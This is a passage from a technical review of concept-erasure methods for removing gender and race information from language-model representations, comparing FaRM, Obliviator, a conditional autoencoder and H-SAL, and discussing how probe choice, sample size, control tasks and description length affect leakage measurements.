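Fairness-aware Rate Maximization (FaRM), Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi's own method, trains a neural network to transform the vectors. Its loss uses the rate-distortion function, which estimates how many bits per vector it takes to store a set of vectors to a given precision ε:

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/(nε²)) ZᵀZ)

Z is the table of n vectors with d numbers each, and I is the identity matrix. The more the vectors' directions vary, the more bits they take. For example, suppose ε is 1, the groups are the same size, every woman's vector is (1, 0) and every man's is (0, 1). Either group alone takes 0.79 bits per vector and the whole set takes 1 bit, so knowing the gender saves 0.21 bits. If each group were instead split evenly between the two vectors, each would also take 1 bit per vector, and knowing the gender would save nothing.

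Without task labels, FaRM maximises the sum of the rate within the groups and the rate of the whole set. The first term spreads out each group's vectors, and the second keeps the vectors varied so that they stay informative. With task labels, FaRM minimises the task loss plus a penalty on the number of bits saved by knowing the attribute. This penalty would not work alone, because the network could keep it low by mapping every text to nearly the same vector.

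The vectors may still reveal the attribute even when the penalty is zero. If every woman's vector were (1, 0) and every man's (−1, 0), each group and the whole set would take 0.79 bits to encode. The penalty would then be zero, but a linear probe could tell the groups apart every time. FaRM's success at hiding an attribute therefore has to be tested empirically.

On the biographies, FaRM without task labels reduced gender leakage from BERT's vectors to 55.6%, less than two points above chance, but profession accuracy fell from 80.9% to 55.8%. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi found that a shallower network or shorter training kept profession accuracy high but left significant leakage. On dialect tweets in which race and sentiment were unrelated, FaRM reduced race leakage from DeepMoji's vectors from 87.7% to 54.2%, while sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.5% to 74.8%. INLP kept slightly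 more sentiment accuracy on these tweets, 75.1%, but left 69.5% leakage.

When task labels are available, FaRM fine-tunes BERT itself, as adversarial training does. On the dialect tweets, ordinary fine-tuning on sentiment left the probe's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for race 18.4 points above the majority baseline. FaRM reduced that gap to 0.2 points, but the F1 score for sentiment fell from 76.9 to 73.2. The biography results are harder to use because Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi report a profession F1 score of 99.9 for fine-tuned BERT both with and without FaRM, whereas Iskander and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT reached 85.2% accuracy, so the data or the scoring must have differed in some important way.

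### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues tested INLP, FaRM and three other earlier methods with stronger probes. On fine-tuned BERT vectors, even with the best of the five methods, the probes predicted race 12 points above chance in the mention task and 13 points above chance in the sentiment task, and predicted gender 14 points above chance in the biographies. FaRM did not repeat its nearly perfect score on the sentiment tweets in this test.

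Their own method, Obliviator, directly minimises a measure of statistical dependence, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Ordinary covariance detects only linear relationships. HSIC also covers relationships between smooth nonlinear functions of the vector and the attribute, such as the product rule in the earlier example. On a sample of n texts, a simple estimate is:

HSIC = (1/n²) trace(K H L H)

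K contains the similarity between every pair of vectors, L contains the similarity between every pair of attribute labels, and H subtracts the averages. HSIC is high if texts with similar vectors tend to have the same label. With a suitable similarity function, such as a Gaussian, the HSIC of a whole population is zero exactly when the vectors and the attribute are independent.

An encoder that minimised only this dependence could discard everything, so Obliviator also uses HSIC to preserve information. Each round has two steps:

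1. Train a small network to transform the vectors. Its loss falls when the new vectors depend less on the attribute, and also when they depend more on the original vectors and on those from the previous round. If task labels are available, the loss also rewards dependence on them.
2. Find nonlinear functions of the new vectors that correlate strongly with the information to be kept but have zero covariance with the attribute. The values of these functions are the input for the next round.

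The rounds continue until probes predict the attribute with close to chance accuracy. Akbari and colleagues also tried doing the whole removal with one network, using either one or four hidden layers. Gender and profession accuracy both fell at first, then levelled off and fluctuated before gender accuracy reached chance.

Obliviator reduced the accuracy of predicting the protected attribute to near chance on all three tasks, both with fine-tuned BERT and with the original BERT vectors. With the original vectors and no task labels, the best earlier method had left it 12, 9 and 8 points above chance. How much task accuracy fell depended on the data and the labels available. On the dialect tweets, sentiment and mention accuracy hardly fell when Obliviator had task labels. They fell more without them, because the loss then cannot directly prioritize task information over other information in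 the vector.

DeepMoji's vectors are an exception. On tweets in which race and sentiment were unrelated, Obliviator without task labels reduced race leakage to 55%, while sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.4% to 74.5%. FaRM's published scores in this setting are almost the same, but Akbari and colleagues measured Obliviator's leakage more strictly, using the highest accuracy among ten probes.

### The conditional autoencoder

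An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an input into a code, and the decoder reconstructs the input from the code. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, published in October 2026, adapts this design for erasure by giving the decoder the attribute as a second input. For a biography with BERT vector x and gender c, it works as follows:

1. The encoder turns x into a code z of 512 numbers.
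2. The decoder receives z and c and tries to reconstruct x.
3. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus λ · HSIC(z, c).

The code z is the erased representation. The decoder receives the gender as an input, so the encoder doesn't need to store it in z, and the HSIC term penalises dependence between z and gender. The encoder must still store everything else the decoder needs to reconstruct x. Training requires gender labels but no profession labels, and the trained encoder needs only the vector.

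The paper criticises Obliviator for using HSIC to preserve information. Shrinking every vector by the same factor loses no information but can reduce HSIC almost to zero. Obliviator normalises the vectors, which reduces this problem but doesn't make HSIC a true measure of information. The paper therefore uses HSIC only to remove the attribute, where a value of zero has a clear meaning, and uses reconstruction to preserve the rest.

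The argument for reconstruction uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If z is independent of the attribute C, then:

I(X; Z) = H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C)

The left side is the information that the code keeps about the original vector. H(X | C) is the uncertainty about the vector when only the gender is known, and H(X | Z, C) is the uncertainty that remains when the code is known too. Perfect reconstruction reduces the last term to zero, so the code keeps H(X | C), the most that any gender-independent code computed from the vector can keep. For example, if a vector held one bit about gender and nine unrelated bits, the ideal code would keep all nine.

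*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* calls a code with both properties perfectly nonlinearly guarded. This is stricter than nonlinear guardedness as defined above, which a constant vector would also satisfy. The proof depends on three ideal conditions:

- The decoder reconstructs every vector exactly.
- The code is independent of the attribute in the whole population, not only in the training sample.
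- Everything else in the vector is independent of the attribute.

The third condition doesn't hold for the biographies. Most of the nurses in Bias in Bios are women, so a code that reveals that someone is a nurse also reveals something about gender. The theorem also doesn't show that training will produce a network that meets its conditions. For imperfect reconstruction, the paper proves the weaker result that a small reconstruction error limits how much other information the code can lose, provided that small errors in the vector don't correspond to large errors in that information. This result doesn't limit leakage of the protected attribute.

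The paper also tested the independence condition on held-out dialect tweets. It compared the HSIC between code and race with the values obtained after shuffling the race labels, using 20 separate samples of each size. At a 5% significance level, the test should reject independence by chance in about one sample in 20. With BERT's original vectors, it rejected independence in all 20 samples of 1,000 tweets. With the erased codes, it rejected independence in none of the samples of 1,000 tweets and 4 of the 20 samples of 2,000. With 5,000 tweets, it rejected independence in 13 of 20 samples for the mention task and 10 of 20 for the sentiment task. Training had therefore removed most but not all of the dependence on race.

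### The October 2026 comparison

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* compared the autoencoder with both versions of Obliviator on Bias in Bios, where chance accuracy for gender is 53.7%. Profession accuracy on BERT's vectors was 80.5% before erasure. When all three methods had brought gender accuracy down to about 56%, profession accuracy was about 74% for the autoencoder, 61% for Obliviator with profession labels and 56% for Obliviator without them. The table adds the results for three other language models. Most of the figures after erasure are approximate.

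| Encoder | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession, no erasure | Profession, autoencoder | Profession, Obliviator (both versions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 56% | 80.5% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | not given | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 84.8% | 76.3% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 63% | 83.4% | 81% | 66–74% |

The autoencoder did best with all four encoders, although it used no profession labels. Its most impressive-looking result was on LLaMA's vectors, where part of the high profession accuracy may reflect weaker erasure, because the gender probe was still 63% accurate, more than nine points above chance. The DeepSeek row is therefore better evidence that nearly complete erasure can leave the vectors useful. Akbari and colleagues described Obliviator's loss of profession accuracy on DeepSeek's vectors as mild when it had profession labels, but in this comparison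 even its better version ended about 15 points below the original vectors.

The paper's scores are somewhat optimistic because it trained every method with five random seeds and reported the run with the best combination of task accuracy and leakage. Akbari and colleagues instead reported their lowest curve. Someone who trains the autoencoder once should expect somewhat worse results. But the paper selected runs the same way for both methods, and a 13-point lead on BERT's vectors is probably too large to be due to the choice of seed.

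The autoencoder's training was also more predictable than the adversarial training described earlier. As training went from 200 to 500 passes through the biographies, gender accuracy fell steadily from 60.4% to 54.7%, and profession accuracy from 76.3% to 72.3%. Raising λ above 5 erased little more of the attribute, but in adversarial training a larger λ sometimes increased leakage or destroyed accuracy on the main task.

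Its advantage in speed is less clear. The paper timed single training steps on an Nvidia H200 processor and estimated from them that the autoencoder's longest training run on BERT's biography vectors would take about 549 seconds, and that 15 rounds of Obliviator without task labels would take 1,506 seconds. But Akbari and colleagues needed 483 seconds to reach chance on the same task with an older processor.

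On the dialect tweets, the autoencoder clearly outperformed the version of Obliviator that doesn't use task labels. Its lead over the version that does was much smaller than on biographies. It matched that version on the mention task and kept more accuracy on the sentiment task when leakage was low. Mention accuracy was 69.1%, and one of the probes predicted race from the mention codes with 52.9% accuracy (chance was 50.1%).

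The decoder can also combine a woman's code with the label "man" to produce a vector like the one her biography might have had if she were a man. A gender classifier trained on BERT's original vectors labelled 99.9% of such vectors as male. These vectors contain gender information again, so low leakage requires using the code instead of the decoder's output.

### Erasure without attribute labels

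All of these methods require the gender or race of the people in the fitting data, which organisations often don't record or may not be allowed to record. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, published in June 2026, uses people's descriptions of themselves instead. Its main task is to predict whether an answer on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, is helpful. The attributes are the answer writer's gender, country, type of display name, reputation on the site and level of activity.

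The method, H-SAL, adapts an earlier linear one called spectral attribute removal (SAL). SAL finds the directions in which the vectors vary most closely with the attribute labels and projects them out. H-SAL replaces each label with a vector h, which a language model computes from the author's "About me" text. It then calculates how the answer vectors x vary together with the profile vectors:

Ω = (1/n) Σ xᵢhᵢᵀ

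A singular value decomposition of Ω ranks the directions in x by how strongly they vary with the profiles. H-SAL removes the top k, 50 in the main experiments, so it can only remove an attribute that the profiles reveal. A label with two values provides at most a couple of directions, but a profile provides many more because it can contain clues to where someone lives, what they do and how senior they are.

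Removing 50 directions might make predictions more equal simply by destroying information. The control for this was to remove 50 random directions from the same vectors. The table gives selected results, averaged over BERT, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each cell shows the accuracy in predicting helpfulness (chance is 50%), then the TPR gap in percentage points. For attributes with more than two groups, the gap is twice the standard deviation of the groups' true positive rates.

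| Site and attribute | No erasure | Random directions | SAL, with labels | H-SAL, with profiles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stack Overflow, reputation | 69.2 / 8.6 | 68.8 / 7.7 | 68.4 / 0.2 | 67.5 / 0.3 |
| Stack Overflow, country | 67.4 / 11.5 | 67.0 / 10.8 | 66.8 / 3.4 | 65.1 / 2.0 |
| Mathematics, country | 61.0 / 9.7 | 60.9 / 9.3 | 60.9 / 7.1 | 57.1 / 4.2 |
| English, activity | 63.6 / 9.6 | 63.0 / 7.6 | 62.2 / 3.6 | 61.7 / 6.5 |
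| Super User, gender | 58.8 / 11.6 | 57.2 / 10.7 | 59.1 / 11.6 | 58.1 / 10.4 |

On Stack Overflow, random removal hardly changed the gaps, while H-SAL almost eliminated the gap for reputation and greatly reduced the one for country. The number of removed directions alone can't explain these gains. H-SAL's advantage over random removal was smaller elsewhere. For activity on the English site, random removal reduced the gap by 2.0 points and H-SAL by 3.1, so most of the improvement may have nothing to do with the profiles. For gender on Super User, H-SAL did only slightly better than random removal.

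H-SAL usually lowers accuracy more than SAL does. The worst case in the table is country on the Mathematics site, where accuracy fell from 11.0 to 7.1 points above chance. H-SAL also removes many more directions than SAL, which makes the two hard to compare. When H-SAL removed only five directions, it left larger gaps than SAL for reputation and activity on all four sites. Profiles are therefore useful when labels are missing, but they are not clearly a better source of information about each attribute.

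The random control removes as many directions as H-SAL but doesn't match how much the vectors vary along them. Directions that vary with the profiles probably account for more of the variation than random ones, so H-SAL may remove more information of every kind. Fifty directions are about 7% of BERT's 768 dimensions but about 1% of the 4,096 in Llama and Mistral, so the control is weaker for the larger models. A stricter control would remove directions with as much variation as H-SAL's but no connection to the profiles.

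The results also don't show how much H-SAL reduces leakage, because *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* measures erasure by the TPR gap and not by a probe's accuracy on the erased vectors. Since H-SAL is linear, a nonlinear probe might still recover much of the information that a linear probe no longer can.

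## How far does the leakage score depend on the probe?

If a probe predicts gender from the vectors of new texts with 80% accuracy, the vectors must contain enough information about gender to allow that accuracy. If it scores 50%, we learn only that this probe did not detect the information. A probe with a different architecture, more training data or better settings might still detect it. Someone worried about privacy wants to know the accuracy of the best possible predictor, which no actual probe can exceed except by luck on a small test set. A measured leakage score is therefore usually a lower bound on that accuracy.

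An experiment in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* shows that a probe can miss information that is still present. The paper compared ways of shifting a language model's internal states so that the model writes less toxic text. One of them, MiMiC, applies an invertible transformation, so it cannot remove any information. Newly trained probes predicted toxicity from the transformed states with 71.3% accuracy, where chance was 50%, but reached 84.9% after the researchers undid the transformation. The transformed states contained the same information in a form that was harder for a probe to learn.

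### Three probes on the same vectors

In an invented example, each text's representation is a single number, and groups A and B have the same number of texts. Half of group A's texts are at +2 and half are at −2, while all of group B's are at 0, so both groups have a mean of 0.

Suppose each text is represented by a single number, which is 0 for every text in group B, 2 for half the texts in group A, and −2 for the other half. The groups are the same size. A fitted logistic probe, which turns a weighted score into a probability, gives every text a 50% probability of belonging to group A, so it does no better than chance. The rule "A if the number is above 1" is right for all of group B and half of group A, so its accuracy is 75%. A probe that first squares the number gets 4 for every text in A and 0 for every text in B, so it classifies every text correctly.

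The threshold rule is linear too, but following it would raise the logistic probe's cross-entropy loss. With the score x − 1, for example, the probe would give the correct group a probability of 73% for three quarters of the texts, but only 5% for the texts from A at −2. Its average loss would be 1.00, compared with 0.69 if it always answered 50%.

Linear guardedness keeps every linear predictor's loss at 0.69 or more, but accuracy can be much higher than 75%. If 90% of group A lay at +1 and 10% at −9, the means would still be equal, but a threshold at 0.5 would be right 95% of the time. A linear classifier can also still treat the groups differently under linear guardedness. In the original example, a hiring tool that accepted everyone above 1 would accept half of group A and nobody from group B.

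### How much the verdict changes

Iskander and colleagues measured the same kind of discrepancy on GloVe, an older set of word embeddings with one fixed vector per word. The attribute was whether a word is male-biased or female-biased. After applying each of four erasure methods, they trained two new support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that separate two groups by the widest possible margin. One SVM was limited to straight boundaries, while the other allowed curved ones.

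| Erasure method | Leakage, linear probe | Leakage, nonlinear probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% |
| INLP | 55.0% | 94.4% |
| RLACE | 53.8% | 92.5% |
| Kernelized concept erasure | 60.0% | 96.2% |
| Gradient-based projection | 56.6% | 69.9% |

RLACE, another linear method, has the least leakage when only the linear probe is used. Iskander and colleagues' own method, iterative gradient-based projection, repeatedly trains a small neural network to predict the attribute and moves each vector to the network's decision boundary. It ranks third with the linear probe, but with the nonlinear probe it has the least leakage by more than 22 points.

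The result for kernelized concept erasure is the most instructive, because the method was designed to remove nonlinear information. It works against one chosen family of curved boundaries, and its designers had already found that a probe from the same family with different settings could still recover the protected attribute. Gradient-based projection passed a harder test, since the SVM was a different kind of classifier from the network used for erasure. But 69.9% is still a substantial leak, and it comes from only one nonlinear probe.

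He and colleagues made a similar comparison with images. They used LEACE to erase visible attributes from the vectors of images in CelebA, a large collection of face photographs, and repeated this for four image encoders and 85 task-attribute pairs. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random image with the attribute above a random image without it, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an expected AUROC of 0.5, whatever the group sizes.

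| Probe for the erased attribute | AUROC, range over four encoders |
| --- | --- |
| Linear, tested on the images used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear, tested on new images | 0.538–0.554 |
| Neural network, tested on new images | 0.863–0.903 |

The first score is exactly 0.5 because LEACE guarantees it on the images used for fitting. The second is close to what sampling error would produce. With 768 dimensions and roughly 93,000 fitting images, small errors in the estimated group means could by themselves allow an AUROC of about 0.55 for groups of equal size. These errors cannot explain the third score, for which the neural network recovered information that LEACE was not designed to remove.

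Nonlinear probes also differ from one another. Besides the five-layer network used for its main results, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* applied three other probes to its autoencoder's codes: a four-layer network, an SVM with curved boundaries, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each vector the most common label among the training vectors closest to it.

| Probe | Gender, biographies | Race, mention tweets | Race, sentiment tweets |
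| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance level | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Four-layer network | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| SVM | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

On the mention tweets, race leakage was 2.8 points above chance with the network and 7.2 points above chance with the nearest-neighbour classifier, the simplest of the three probes. On the sentiment tweets the order was reversed, and the nearest-neighbour classifier scored slightly below chance. No probe was the strongest in every case, so a probe chosen because it performed best on one dataset may miss a leak on another. The erasure still looks good with any of these probes, but using only the network would have understated the leak in the mention codes by more than half.

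The safest practice is to try several kinds of probe and report the highest score. Choosing the probe on the test data would make that score slightly too high, so He and colleagues used separate validation images to choose between a linear and a neural probe.

### When a linear probe has too little to work with

A leakage score can also be weak because of the texts used. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) describe an auditor who trains a linear probe on a language model's internal states. With the same model throughout, the probe's AUROC is 1.0 on pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", 0.70 on a corpus in which about seven in ten sentences mention no demographic attribute, and 0.55 on a hundred sentences with even fewer such mentions.

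Their theory explains the drop by the share of texts that carry a demographic marker, such as the word "woman". They call this share the purity, α. The vectors of marked texts form two bell-shaped clusters, one for each group, with centres s standard deviations apart. Neutral texts form a third cluster halfway between them, regardless of their label. The highest AUROC that any linear probe can reach is then:

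AUROC = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. AUROC is based on pairs of texts, one from each group. In a share α² of the pairs, both texts are marked, and the probe can use the full distance between the clusters to order them. In a share 2α(1 − α), only one text is marked, and the probe can use only half that distance. In the remaining pairs, neither text is marked, and the probe orders them at chance.

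When the clusters are far apart, both Φ terms are almost 1. With α at 0.3, the ceiling is therefore 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245, or 0.755. Under these assumptions, this ceiling also applies to nonlinear probes, because a neutral text's vector contains no information about the group.

Hai and Li also calculate how many texts an audit needs. If a probe has found nothing, its AUROC on n new texts, half from each group, varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n). For 100 texts that is 0.058, so the auditor's 0.55 is well within the noise. To detect a given AUROC, the test set needs approximately:

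n = (z₁ + z₂)² / (3 · (AUROC − 0.5)²)

Here z₁ is 1.64 for a 5% risk of a false alarm and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real signal. With well-separated clusters, the audit needs about 230 texts if one in ten is marked and about 5,300 if only one in fifty is. These figures assume an ideal probe. In simulations, trained probes needed a share of marked texts roughly 2 to 2.5 times as high. When a smaller audit finds nothing, Hai and Li recommend reporting it as underpowered, not as evidence that the model is unbiased.

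The theory also covers vectors that lie on a curved surface. A linear probe can use only the straight-line distance between two clusters, which cannot exceed the surface's diameter, however long the distance along the surface is. A nonlinear probe could in principle use the longer distance, but in simulations with noise in every direction, neither an SVM with curved boundaries nor a neural network benefited from it.

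Hai and Li tested six models (four sizes of GPT-2, plus BERT and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) on four attributes (gender, race, religion and age). They built matching sentences from templates, changing only the word or phrase that marks the group, and made neutral versions with words such as "person". When every sentence was marked, AUROC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations, although the estimated distance s ranged from 8 to 40. A perfect score on such pairs therefore can't show which model separates the groups more strongly.

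With 300 sentences, 30% of them marked, AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. The theory predicted about 0.755, a ceiling that a trained probe approaches only with more data. Hai and Li then varied the purity and predicted each curve from a single estimate of s. The median error was 0.015 and the largest was 0.048. The theory therefore describes these sentences well, but they all came from templates. When a language model paraphrased the marked sentences, the distances shrank by about half or more.

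Nonlinear probes generally did worse than the linear probe in Hai and Li's 72 tests, which used 300 sentences each. AUROC was typically 0.068 lower for the curved SVM and 0.015 lower for the neural network. The linear probe detected the attribute in 69 tests, the network in 53 and the SVM in 46. Hai and Li used vectors without any erasure, so the linear signal was strong, and 300 sentences were too few to train a flexible probe well. The CelebA result seems to be the opposite, but there LEACE had removed most of the linear signal, and He and colleagues trained their neural probe on more than 20,000 images. A more flexible probe can therefore give a lower score when data is scarce, which is another reason to include a linear one.

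Some of the neutral sentences still carried gender associations. Hai and Li applied the gender probe they had trained on marked sentences to neutral sentences that named a stereotypically male or female occupation. The probe distinguished the two kinds of occupation with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.87, depending on the model. This didn't distort the main results, because Hai and Li had given neutral sentences random gender labels. In real biographies, gender and occupation are related, so counting words like "she" would underestimate how much gender information a probe can use.

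They also found that a common way of testing significance produces many false positives. Researchers often split the same data several times, train a probe on each split and treat the scores as independent. With five splits of pure noise, 22% to 37% of these tests detected a signal, when the intended rate was 5%. A leakage score slightly above chance may be such a false positive.

### Leakage that does not transfer

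A high leakage score can also mislead if the probe has learned something peculiar to its dataset. Barrett and colleagues, including Elazar, tested this in 2019 on the PAN16 mention encoders. They distinguish correlations that hold in most contexts, such as the one between gender and the phrase "as a mother", from those that hold only in one kind of text or arise by chance in a finite sample.

They retrained the encoders with and without an adversary, trained a probe on each encoder, and tested each probe on 10,000 tweets by users who were not in the training data. Then they ran texts from other collections through the same encoders and applied the same probes without retraining. Chance is 50% throughout.

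| Test texts | Age, ordinary | Age, adversarial | Gender, ordinary | Gender, adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAN16, other users | 67.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| 100 new Twitter users | – | – | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Another Twitter collection | – | – | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

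Nearly all the leakage disappeared outside PAN16, even for the ordinary encoders. The main exception was age on blogs, which the probe predicted with 55.1% accuracy from the adversarially trained encoder and 50.6% from the ordinary one. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the leakage Elazar and Goldberg measured was specific to their sample and would not bias decisions about new texts.

That conclusion is too strong. They did not test age on a new Twitter collection, so for the attribute with the largest leak, the probe may have failed to transfer because the texts changed from tweets to blogs and reviews. They also did not train new probes on the new texts. The hotel review vectors may well encode the writer's age differently from the tweet vectors, in which case a probe trained on reviews could find it even though the transferred probe did not.

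The experiment shows that a leakage score depends on which labelled examples are available to train the probe. Someone who knows the ages of a few hundred users in a collection could estimate the ages of others in it, since the PAN16 probe worked on users outside its training data, but with labels only from another source they would have learned almost nothing about users' ages from these vectors. A privacy audit should test whichever of these situations it is meant to guard against, and a claim that an encoder leaks age in general needs evidence from several collections.

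Misleading correlations in the training data can also lower a probe's score. Hai and Li resampled their training sentences so that gender was correlated with whether a sentence was about a profession or a character trait, then tested the probe on balanced sentences. With a strong correlation, AUROC fell from 0.699 to 0.615, although they drew only one sample at each strength. The probe had presumably learned to rely partly on the topic.

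The problem is worse when a probe also guides the erasure. INLP removes whatever direction its classifier uses, so if the classifier relies partly on profession, INLP also removes information about profession. Kumar and colleagues argued in 2022 that probing classifiers are unreliable for both detecting and removing concepts. Iskander and colleagues cite Kumar and colleagues' observation that every INLP step shrinks the vectors, which eventually reach zero. In the earlier example, the vectors for the four biographies reached zero after two rounds.

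### Control tasks

Barrett and colleagues also tested their probes on PAN16 tweets with shuffled labels, and the scores were close to 50%. Any already trained probe would score about 50% on random labels, so this doesn't show how much the probe could memorise. Measuring that requires training a probe on random labels, and Hewitt and Liang introduced a way to do this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019).

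Their subject was grammar. A probe that labels "walk" as a verb may have found grammatical information in the vector, or it may simply have learned which word the vector stands for and memorised the label, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains. A control task separates the two possibilities. It gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and relabels the whole corpus accordingly, so that "walk" might be a preposition wherever it occurs. A new probe with the same architecture then learns the random labels. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

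selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with 95% accuracy on the real task and 90% on the control task has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 95% is weak evidence that the representations encode grammar. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes low selectivity to mean that one can't tell what the probe has used. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than neural ones with similar accuracy in predicting parts of speech.

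For protected attributes, the natural control task assigns random labels to people instead of words. It could give each Twitter user a random gender and apply it to all of that user's tweets. If tweets by the same user appear in both the training and the test data, a probe that can identify users will score above 50%, and the excess shows how much of the apparent gender leakage could come from identifying users. If no user appears in both, the training labels don't help predict the test labels, so the control score should be about 50%.

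*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses similar controls in another setting. Its probes predict from a language model's internal state whether inserting that state elsewhere will help the model solve a task. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. With Llama 3.1 8B, the original probes' AUROC was on average 0.284 higher than the second control's. With Qwen 2.5 7B the average difference was 0.263, so the probes had learned more than position.

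Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues criticise selectivity in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) because control tasks are unlike real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label every time. A probe therefore does best by simply memorising each word's label and guessing the most common label for unknown words.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity gave the wrong ranking. The paper's method prompts the language model itself for the labels instead of training a separate classifier. It scored 74.5% on the control task, which uses random labels, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real task. That gap would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper's explanation is that control tasks assume accuracy on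 random labels comes from the probe alone, which need not be true.

Whether a probe's accuracy comes from the encoder or from the probe itself matters less for leakage than for grammar. Linguists want to know which is responsible, but it makes no difference to a patient whose race someone has inferred from a vector. If a powerful probe succeeds on people who were not in its training data, the information is recoverable, however much the probe contributed.

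### Description length and usable information

Accuracy also doesn't measure how hard the attribute was to extract. Two probes may both reach 90%, one after training on 100 labelled examples and the other after 800. Voita and Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), proposed measuring this difference in bits. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the vectors, but only the sender knows the attribute labels. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. The easier the labels are to predict from the vectors, the fewer bits the sender needs.

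One way to calculate it is to send the labels in blocks:

L = n₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels of block i + 1 | vectors of block i + 1)

K is the number of attribute values, and n₁ is the size of the first block, which the sender transmits without a trained probe. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and pᵢ is the probability it gives to the correct labels of the next block. Sending a label takes almost no bits if the probe confidently predicts it, but many if the probe is confidently wrong.

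Suppose 1,000 texts are split equally between two groups. Encoding their group labels without the vectors takes 1,000 bits. Suppose also that a probe learns nothing until it has a certain number of labels, and from then on is right 90% of the time and 90% confident, so each remaining label takes 0.469 bits. If the probe needs 100 labels with one set of vectors, the total is 100 + 900 × 0.469, or 522 bits. If it needs 800 with another set, the total is 894 bits. The final accuracy is 90% in both cases, but the first set compresses the labels by a factor of 1.9 and the second by only 1.1. Iskander and colleagues report this factor alongside leakage.

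Memorising labels doesn't help the probe here, because it has to predict each label before learning it. A second version of the method instead counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, so a more complicated probe does better only if its predictions save more bits than its added complexity uses. Voita and Titov deliberately used a probe that Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity, and argue that description length works without the tuning that selectivity requires.

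Usable information makes the dependence on the probe part of the definition. It is the reduction in uncertainty about an attribute C that a chosen family of predictors V can achieve with the representation Z:

I_V(Z → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | Z)

H_V(C | Z) is the lowest expected value of −log₂ f(C | Z) that any predictor f in the family can reach, and H_V(C) is the lowest value without the vectors. For two equal groups, H_V(C) is 1 bit. In the example with group A at +2 and −2 and group B at 0, the result depends on the family as follows:

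| Family of predictors | Best accuracy after fitting | Usable information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic | 50% | 0 bits |
| One threshold, with a free probability on each side | 75% | 0.31 bits |
| Logistic, with the squared number as input | 100% | 1 bit |

With the threshold at 1, every text above it belongs to A, which leaves no uncertainty about those texts. Two thirds of the texts below it belong to B, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty for each. These texts make up three quarters of the total, so the average uncertainty is 0.69 bits, a reduction of 0.31 bits.

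A representation is linearly guarded if it contains no information about the protected attribute that the logistic family of probes can use, and nonlinearly guarded if it contains none that any family can use. Enlarging a family can never reduce its usable information, since the old predictors remain available. The estimate can still fall, as it did for Hai and Li's nonlinear probes, because a probe trained on limited data may be far from the best member of its family. The trained probe's average loss on new texts can't be lower than the best member's, so the estimate is again a lower bound, this time on the information usable by a family that the researcher has named.

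## Why does removing leakage sometimes cost accuracy and sometimes not?

Lower leakage often comes with lower task accuracy, but the two scores can move in any combination. The table gives an example of each combination. Three are from Elazar and Goldberg, who trained encoders to predict sentiment and probed them for race. The example with the diverse adversaries is from Han and colleagues' experiment on the skewed Moji data, which probed the classifier's output scores.

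| Change | Accuracy | Leakage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding an adversary, balanced tweets | 67.4% → 64.7% | 64.5% → 56.0% |
| Training on skewed instead of balanced tweets | 67.4% → 79.5% | 64.5% → 73.5% |
| Adding three diverse adversaries, skewed training tweets | 71.6% → 74.5% | 70.1% → 61.1% |
| Enlarging the adversary from 300 to 1,000 units, skewed tweets | 76.8% → 70.5% | 60.6% → 68.4% |

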